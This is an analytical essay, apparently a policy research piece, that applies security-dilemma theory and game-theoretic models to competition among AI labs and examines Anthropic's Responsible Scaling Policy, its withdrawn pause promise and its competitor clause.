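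A state can adopt a defensive posture by itself, for example by buying forts rather than tanks even where tanks would give it more protection for the money. Jervis suggested that the United States might give up some of its ability to protect shipping from Soviet submarines to reassure Moscow that it was not threatening Soviet missile submarines. Such a choice is informative only if the other side can tell offence from defence.

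Unilateral restraint means that a state keeps smaller forces than it thinks it needs. This can work even where the same weapons serve for attack and defence, because cutting them reduces the state's power to attack, though it also reduces its power to defend itself.

That exposure is the core of Montgomery's criticism. Even a defensive advantage creates problems, because greedy states then adopt defensive forces too, and observers can't identify the security seekers by their forces. A state must also make large concessions to prove its motives, since small ones would leave it quite safe. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only where observers can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

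This criticism limits Glaser's claims about proof more than his claims about cooperation. Suppose that a strong defence raises each lab's score for holding back alone to 1.5 and cuts the greedy lab's score for exploiting its rival from 5 to 2.5. The greedy lab will then hold back too, provided it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to race. Its rival can't infer its motives from that restraint, as Montgomery would expect, but has less need to know them. The criticism is far more damaging where offence is strong, because that is when rivals most need proof of each other's motives and a security seeker can't give it without serious risk.

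Montgomery's neutral balance makes signals safe and informative, but it may be bad for states in other ways. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few arms. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and later rises again, so it is lowest at some intermediate balance.

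### What counts as defence for an AI lab?

For an AI lab, a purely defensive measure would make the lab or the public safer without helping the lab overtake a rival. Little of what labs do is purely defensive.

A security seeker may do capability research, even though it looks like plain offence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a lab's safety practices because those practices attract staff and customers (Amodei, 2026). He thinks this works best if the careful lab is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A greedy lab would seek the lead too. Jervis thought the security dilemma was at its worst when states could gain security only by expanding, since peaceful states then had to act like aggressors.

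Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, helps labs compete, even though it ought to be the clearest case of defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define an aligned system roughly as one that acts as its users or designers intend, which is also what customers pay for. A model that follows instructions more reliably is therefore both safer and easier to sell. Some safety work may also require stronger models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the argument that results from weak models may not carry over to powerful ones, and that powerful models could themselves do alignment research. If so, a lab has a safety reason to build the powerful models its rivals fear.

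Jervis described a similar problem with submarines. A country that relies on them for defence has to study how an enemy might find them, to be sure they are safe, but the same research would help it hunt the enemy's submarines.

Even safety work that does nothing for the product can help a lab compete. Amodei tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. This may well spread good habits, but a rival that has just lost a researcher has little reason to see the practice as restraint. Publishing a safety method helps somewhat, because competitors can then use it too, whereas keeping it secret gives the lab an advantage.

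Security for a model's weights is the closest thing AI companies have to a fort, because it keeps thieves out and takes nothing from anyone else. But forts can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would reconsider their foreign policies, because France could no longer enter German territory. Good security similarly helps a leading lab keep its lead, whatever the lab intends to do with that lead.

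Purchases of computing power are harder still to classify, since the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run safety tests. Land-based nuclear missiles raised the same difficulty in the Cold War, because they could be used to retaliate or to strike first. A state that wanted a large margin of safety might buy as many as one that planned an attack. Jervis thought observers could sometimes judge a state's intentions by the quantity of arms it sought. In 1939, for example, Neville Chamberlain thought German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why Hitler wanted more. Rivals can't easily judge an AI lab this way, because no amount of computing power would make the lab safe from their progress.

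A lab that withholds a model shows some restraint by forgoing the sales, but it may still use the model to write code and run experiments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AI models write 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, so a lab could get much of a model's competitive value without selling it. Jervis observed that weapons which depend on surprise are nearly always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed ones. Competitors who discovered a secret model could be more alarmed by it than by one on sale. To reassure them, the lab would also have to limit its own use of the model and let someone verify that it had, although thorough checks may expose the lab's secrets.

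AI development has some of Simon's clear ground. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit comes closest to a ban on an offensive weapon, because it applies to the process most likely to put one lab too far ahead for rivals to catch up. But even this process has a defensive use if AI systems that do research can also work on alignment. AI development therefore belongs mostly in the top row of Jervis's table, where rivals can't infer a lab's motives from the kind of work it does.

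### When can one lab afford to hold back alone?

Which column it belongs in depends on what happens to a lab that stops while others carry on. A lab with a six-month lead can stop for a few weeks, as labs did in 2026, and still be ahead. But a follower has no particular reason to be reassured. Jervis warned that a state which is safe because it is stronger than others will worry them, since its safety gives it a base from which to exploit them. When leads are short, stopping is riskier for the leader, because a lab that is one month ahead and stops for two will end up one month behind.

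How much that matters depends on how fast followers catch up. Imitation could be the labs' version of the 50-cent defence. If a lab one month behind can work at one and a half times the leader's pace by copying what the leader has already shown to work, it will draw level in two months. Easy copying lets rivals overtake a lab during a pause, but it also helps that lab recover afterwards.

Anthropic's history offers some evidence that a lab can recover after falling behind. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It started years after OpenAI and Google, so it must have come from behind, and in late 2026 its models are still among the strongest available. The same history can also be read less hopefully, as evidence that an established leader can quickly lose its place. Amodei is also describing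 his own company, and his claim is about a commercial lead, not a technical one. A lab could lose customers for a few months without falling behind in research, but catching up would be harder if it lost enough revenue to fall behind in buying chips.

Labs can't be sure how large their leads are. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Labs also withhold models, which adds to the uncertainty. A cautious lab will tend to assume that its rivals are closer than they look.

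Recursive self-improvement could change the balance more than anything else because, as Patell and Guest note, a small initial lead may compound. Suppose AI does the research at two labs and doubles each lab's capability every month. On some scale, lab A starts at 2 and lab B at 1. A stops for two months while B carries on to 4. Six months after A resumes, A is at 128 and B is at 256. A is still only one month behind, but the gap in capability has grown from 2 to 128. Whether B's lead is decisive depends on what B can do with it in a month, such as signing up A's customers or buying the chips A needs.

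The 2026 evidence supports two readings of how close recursive self-improvement is. The Council on Foreign Relations sees it approaching at an astonishing rate, and reports that in the second quarter of the year a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. But writing code is only part of research. If it takes half of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast shortens the project by about 44 per cent. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and those experiments take time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much.

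Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether even a large lead in capability would let the winner of a race between states control the losers. If it wouldn't, they point out, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers might catch up in time. Other writers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Both points also apply to labs.

The balance can be misjudged in either direction. If labs wrongly believe that a small lead will be decisive, they may race needlessly, much as Europe's armies rushed to attack in 1914. Britain and France made the opposite mistake between the wars. They expected the defence to keep its advantage and thought a relaxed military posture was safe, while Germany looked for a way to break the stalemate and found it in the Blitzkrieg.

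Recursive self-improvement might also make racing more dangerous for everyone, which would favour restraint. If the shared danger takes 3 points from both labs whenever either races, and the other scores stay as in the original example, the security seeker's threshold falls from two thirds to one third. Even the greedy lab would then hold back if it thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to do so. But if a small lead is decisive, holding back alone might score −10 before the deduction. The security seeker would then need to be 75 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, compared with 92 per cent without the shared danger.

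On the evidence so far, the right-hand column fits AI development better, since a late starter has caught up with the leaders and no lab has built a lead that its rivals can't close. Labs that expect recursive self-improvement soon may still behave as though they were in the left-hand column. While a lab can still recover from a pause, even a greedy lab could pause, so rivals learn little about its motives from one. Once a small lead might be decisive, a pause would be much stronger evidence of restraint, but a security seeker would have to be almost certain it could trust its rivals before risking one.

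## Do AI companies race out of fear or for gain?

A lab may race because it fears being left behind or because it sees a chance to get ahead. If it believes a rival's pledge to hold back, it has less to fear, but it also has a better chance to overtake that rival.

Splitting the scores from the worked example into two parts shows this. A lab's *fear* is how much worse it would do by holding back than by racing if its rival raced. Its *temptation* is how much better it would do by racing than by holding back if its rival held back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the advantage of racing is *p* × temptation + (1 − *p*) × fear.

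Both labs in the example have a fear of 2, since each scores 2 when both race and 0 when it alone holds back. The greedy lab's temptation is also 2, while the security seeker's is −1 because it would rather both labs held back than race alone. The last row of the table adds a greedy lab with a bigger prize, which would score 7 instead of 5 for exploiting its rival.

| Lab | Fear | Temptation | Advantage of racing at *p* = 0.4 | Advantage of racing at *p* = 0.8 |
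|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Greedy lab | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Greedy lab with a bigger prize | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

A pledge that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.8 stops the security seeker from racing, makes no difference to the ordinary greedy lab, and makes the lab with the bigger prize more eager to race. If racing also required new chips costing 3 points, that last lab would race only if the pledge were made, so even a sincere pledge would start a race.

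The security seeker is in a Stag Hunt, also called an assurance game, while the greedy labs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make a company more willing to develop AI carefully: more trust that others will do the same, more to gain if everyone is careful, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from exploiting others' care, and more to lose if nobody is careful. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

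For the security seeker in the example, shifting any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of restraint lowers the trust it needs from two thirds to one half. Even with complete trust in its rival, the greedy lab would hold back only if its reward for mutual restraint rose by more than 2 points or its reward for exploiting its rival fell by more than 2 points.

Askell and her co-authors expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because a little cheating can then change who leads. They also point out that being first may be worth less than companies think, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. And if the race has no finish line, companies can respond to each other's conduct repeatedly, which makes cheating less profitable.

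### Does a shared danger remove the temptation?

A lab may not want to race, even against a rival that is standing still, if winning could destroy it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large the risk must be for this to hold. Suppose winning with the AI under control is worth *W*, a catastrophe does harm *D*, and whoever builds the AI loses control of it with probability *q*. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while every lab gets 0 if nobody builds. Building alone is therefore worse than nobody building once *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a risk above 10 per cent turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

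According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it probably non-negligible. Whether such a risk deters them from racing depends on how bad they think catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. One reader replied that a leader who expects powerful AI to defeat ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. If that leader values winning as much as he dreads catastrophe, the temptation to race disappears only once the risk exceeds 50 per cent.

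Even then the lab needs to trust its rival. Suppose *W* is 1, *D* is 9, the harm from losing to a rival is 1, and each lab has an even chance of winning if both race. At a risk of 11 per cent, the lab must be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. At 20 per cent, it need be only 44 per cent sure, but this rises to 71 per cent if it would hate its rival's victory five times as much. Dread of a rival doesn't determine which game the labs are in, as the essay notes, but it can greatly increase how believable a pledge must be.

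Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful result for governments racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these scores, a state does better to hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. But they assume defensive realism, because they want to show that people who favour racing for security are wrong even if their premises are accepted. Their model therefore can't be used to test whether the players really are security seekers.

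Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start instead from the Prisoner's Dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But it would still do better to race if it had any doubt that its rival would hold back, so the argument also needs the cooperation and deterrence they recommend.

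All of this assumes that a lab adds to the danger by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the possible catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy its system, however large it is. A lab that expects the same disaster whoever goes first therefore has no reason to let a rival go first.

The danger doesn't cancel out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because it depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone. In its model, two firms care only about their own profits, and each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and a bigger gap can only make that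 disaster more likely.

If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A believable pledge could matter most in that middle range, since firms would ignore it at low risk and hardly need it at high risk. These results also mean that a purely commercial firm may pace itself, provided it expects its own speed to endanger its profits.

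### Would rivals slow down if one lab did?

Besides racing or holding back, a lab can slow down a little, and so can its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for preventing disaster.

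If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. All the firms can end up better off. The firms in the model want the prize, so a rival doesn't have to be frightened to respond to a pledge. A greedy lab that won't stop may still slow down when it has less competition. However, the result depends on a convincing commitment, and the model doesn't show how an ordinary promise could be convincing.

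*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one AI lab slows down, its rivals may speed up. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A surviving lab keeps the value of its existing business, and one lab also wins a prize. When one of *N* labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times that existing value.

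With two labs, the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's existing business; with four, more than eight times; and with five, more than fifteen times. One lab's restraint improves the others' chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a disaster. But when several labs remain in contention, the restraint also makes each month of extra speed more useful to them. In Gan's main three-lab example, the two effects cancel exactly when the restraint is small. Greater restraint makes the rivals slow down, but only part of the way.

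In Gan's hypothetical scenario, three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why labs might all want the slower pace and still abandon it, because once they had all slowed down, each could gain by speeding up again.

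### Can knowing more about rivals make a race worse?

A pledge is supposed to help by giving rivals information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known model of an AI race, gives a reason to be wary of this idea. In the model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's caution is also the probability that the AI works safely. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

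The table gives the probability of disaster calculated from their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, whose abilities can differ by up to twice the full range of caution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing, neither can tell whether cutting a corner would win the race, and the average benefit is too small to justify the risk. When they know everything, the leading team is only as cautious as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.3 it chooses a caution of 0.3. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk figures from 33 to 19 per cent and from 42 to 23 per cent. The pattern has exceptions: where ability and enmity are both low, teams that know all about one another can be safer than teams that know only about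 themselves, and extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot.

Enmity combines fear and gain, since a team may score high because it dreads its rival or because it badly wants to win. A pledge might help by lowering enmity, even if it slowed no one. If a lab convinced its rivals that it would use powerful AI in ways they could accept, they would mind its victory less and have less reason to cut corners.

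Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose how cautious to be only once and can't react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously, so openness lets them punish cheating. Labs that release one model after another are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unless a single hidden advance could decide the race.

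Rivals may also disbelieve what they learn. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two labs with private systems for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab benefits if its warning slows a rival, even if the warning is exaggerated, so the rival may dismiss it as manipulation. Labs that fear losing their place can then get stuck requiring too much evidence of danger before they act, and even a compelling warning fails to produce a joint response.

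A lab that shows its rivals only the most alarming evidence makes their mistrust worse. Its warning is most credible when a rival is nearly able to verify it. This is a problem for pledges, because the labs best able to check a warning are those just behind the lab that issued it, and they also have the best chance of overtaking that lab if it pauses.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

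Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a competitor. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Pairs of participants played companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

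The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

The experimenters had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and neither held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Nor did a separate test of people's appetite for risk predict their choices. (The 10 per cent treatment was a later addition.)

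Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Without a control for players' first choices, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was estimated to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

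Fernández Domingos and Han list several limits of their experiment. The race was short and highly simplified, the main findings came from exploratory analysis, and the design cannot show that one player's choice caused the next. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone.

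The experiment also can't separate fear from gain, because its rules gave every player a reason to choose Unsafe. A player who did so once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe had at least a 90 per cent chance of taking the whole prize. If both always chose Safe, they would split it. A player who copied an Unsafe opponent could therefore have been protecting half the prize or trying to win all of it. Still, the copying suggests that people respond more to what they see a rival do than to the size of the danger they face. The players made no promises, so the experiment doesn't test whether promises alone would have worked.

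### What do the companies' words and conduct reveal?

Fudenberg and Koh report that by late September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all voiced support for slowing AI development. Their support doesn't establish that their labs are security seekers, because greedy labs would also welcome a general slowdown. The greedy lab in the worked example scores 3 if both labs hold back and 2 if both race, so it would sign an agreement to hold back, though it would cheat if it could.

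The statements do count against a third possibility, that the labs would rather race than stop together, but they don't show what a lab would do if only its rivals stopped. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the Harris School's summary that firms may support common rules not only out of concern for the public, but also because the rules relieve them of the pressure to keep up. Critics of pacing suspect a more selfish motive, that government intervention would protect the established firms' profits.

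AI executives' statements about China are also hard to interpret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Altman and Amodei as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. That fear may be honest, but it is also convenient, since OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material that would have cost it money.

The commercial rewards for being first are easier to see. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mention customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. Anthropic's investors expect it to capture such rewards. But a lab also needs money to buy the chips that keep it at the frontier, so even a lab that cares only about safety has to compete for customers, and its bid for a rival's contract would look the same as that of a lab seeking profit.

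Gan tries to measure how important the prize is. The model adds up the danger from the whole field as a cumulative hazard, in which a total of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the main example, a lab that ignored the prize would stop speeding up once each month saved added more than 0.0075 to that total. The racing labs accept 0.083 per month saved, and Gan attributes the difference to the contest for the prize. However, Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then set the strength of the contest to match. The labs in the model also lose only the prize when a rival wins, so a lab racing out of fear would appear to be racing for gain.

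The evidence best fits labs that race out of both fear and desire for gain, in proportions that depend on what they are competing for. Ordinary product releases bring in customers and carry little risk of catastrophe, so a lab probably gains by launching while a rival keeps its pledge to wait. With recursive self-improvement, leaders who take a 10 per cent risk of disaster seriously may not want to go first if they can be sure that nobody else will. A pledge limited to the most dangerous steps is therefore more likely to reassure rivals than a promise to slow down in general.

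### What if some players make no pledge?

Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will too, and it thinks each rival has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others. With two rivals, it is 81 per cent sure that both will hold back. With four, it is just under 66 per cent sure that all will, so it races.

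More competitors can also strengthen the temptation. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as their number rises. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it stayed in the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. In Gan's main calculation, two racing labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, three spend 50 per cent, and four or five spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. If each extra lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

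Chinese developers are the most important outsiders to any pledge among American labs, since the three that the Future of Life Institute graded had no published safety framework. An American lab might trust its domestic rivals completely and still race if it thought there was only a 50% chance that Chinese labs would hold back. But an outsider that is well behind does not have to ruin an agreement right away. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always runs at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits until safety or the follower catches up. American labs could similarly pause for as long as their lead over the Chinese labs lasted.

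American labs might also be wrong about what China is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing towards AGI. That evidence is more than a year old, and Chinese policy may have changed since. If the study was right at the time, American labs that raced out of fear of China risked provoking China to race too.

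Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, add competitors who have promised nothing, and a lab that delays its own release can lose customers to them. But they may also make a lead less valuable, because users have a cheap alternative. When Gan halves the effect of arriving early on the contest for the prize, the three labs cut research from 50 to 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

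If every lab published every finding immediately, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, since none could get ahead. Real open-weight releases fall well short of that, because developers publish after a delay and keep some research private. Their published findings also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out of the model.

Governments can overrule whatever the labs agree among themselves. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous. If it cared only about survival, it would build the superintelligence. Promises between American companies would not change this calculation, and the government might press the companies to break them.

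A government could also ease the race. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a public AI project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before. In one of Gan's calculations, requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the extra safety by raising the share that goes to research from 50 to 75 per cent.

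## What have the labs promised, and what would keeping it cost them?

The White House accord sets no limit on how fast labs can develop AI. The labs' own promises come closest to setting one. A lab that promises to stop under certain conditions is trying to limit its own future choices. A rival deciding whether to believe the promise has to consider what the lab would lose by stopping, what it would lose by breaking the promise, and whether it could rewrite the promise before breaking it.

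### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

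The company's promise made no exception for what its rivals might be doing. A lab that kept such a promise while a rival raced would have fallen behind, so keeping it would have been strong evidence that the lab was not greedy.

But Anthropic had left its most demanding duties, those for ASL-4 and above, largely undefined. In a post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it did this deliberately, while defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about the models they would cover, and it expected to need help from governments by then.

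Rivals did see Anthropic keep the easier part of its promise. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it reports that it could do this alone at reasonable cost. In Kydd's model, a greedy player would also cooperate when so little was at stake. Rivals therefore learned little from the episode about what Anthropic would do if a safeguard delayed its work by several months.

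Anthropic had also begun to loosen some of the terms. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small breaches in the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That version kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Each change was small and had a technical justification, but a rival could see that Anthropic sometimes amended awkward requirements.

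### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the entire industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the industry list, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

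The reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The danger to society comes from all AI developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without any, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

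The February post says Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies did not settle whether the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before those studies finished. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention towards competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

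This is the fear of being exploited, applied to companies. It fits a security seeker, which will hold back only if it trusts its rival. Such a lab could not sensibly have promised to hold back regardless of what its rival did, and a rival that understood its position might not have believed that promise. But a greedy lab that wanted to escape a burdensome commitment could give the same explanation.

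Instead of withdrawing its promise, Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the intent of the policy. Because Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, rivals at least knew that it no longer held.

### When would Anthropic delay now?

The new policy has a *competitor clause*, a passage that makes the lab's duties depend on what rivals do. The clause is an appendix with three scenarios. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, words them as follows:

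| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Does it require delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, if necessary, until it has done so |
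| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

If Anthropic ever delayed because it was in the lead, its rivals would learn a good deal about its motives, since a greedy lab wants a lead in order to exploit it and would be least willing to give that up. The clause also limits Anthropic's loss by letting it start again once the lead is gone. But a follower could end the delay just by catching up, and the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. With three companies making the strongest models in late 2026, it may never have that evidence.

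The clause about competitors' safety measures resembles the Stag Hunt. Rivals can oblige Anthropic to adopt strong safeguards by adopting them and proving it, but only if every competitor at that level does so. If all labs adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others, and no one would break a promise whether they were all careful or all careless.

General upleveling asks for much less, since it covers only safeguards that are cheap to copy.

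None of the scenarios covers a highly capable, careless rival that is close behind. Racing pressure is greatest in that case, and Anthropic has not promised to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, and since April 2026 its policy has explicitly said that it remains free to do so. This gives a rival little assurance, because any lab is free to pause.

Anthropic itself judges whether a scenario applies. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be certain and will have to use its best judgment. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and this officer and the chief executive decide together whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If they want to go ahead largely because other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant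 to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also set out how its safeguards compare with its rivals'.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Both scenarios that can require delay involve a highly capable model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has reached double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improved as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, at double the rate they would improve as much as they would from an 81-fold increase.

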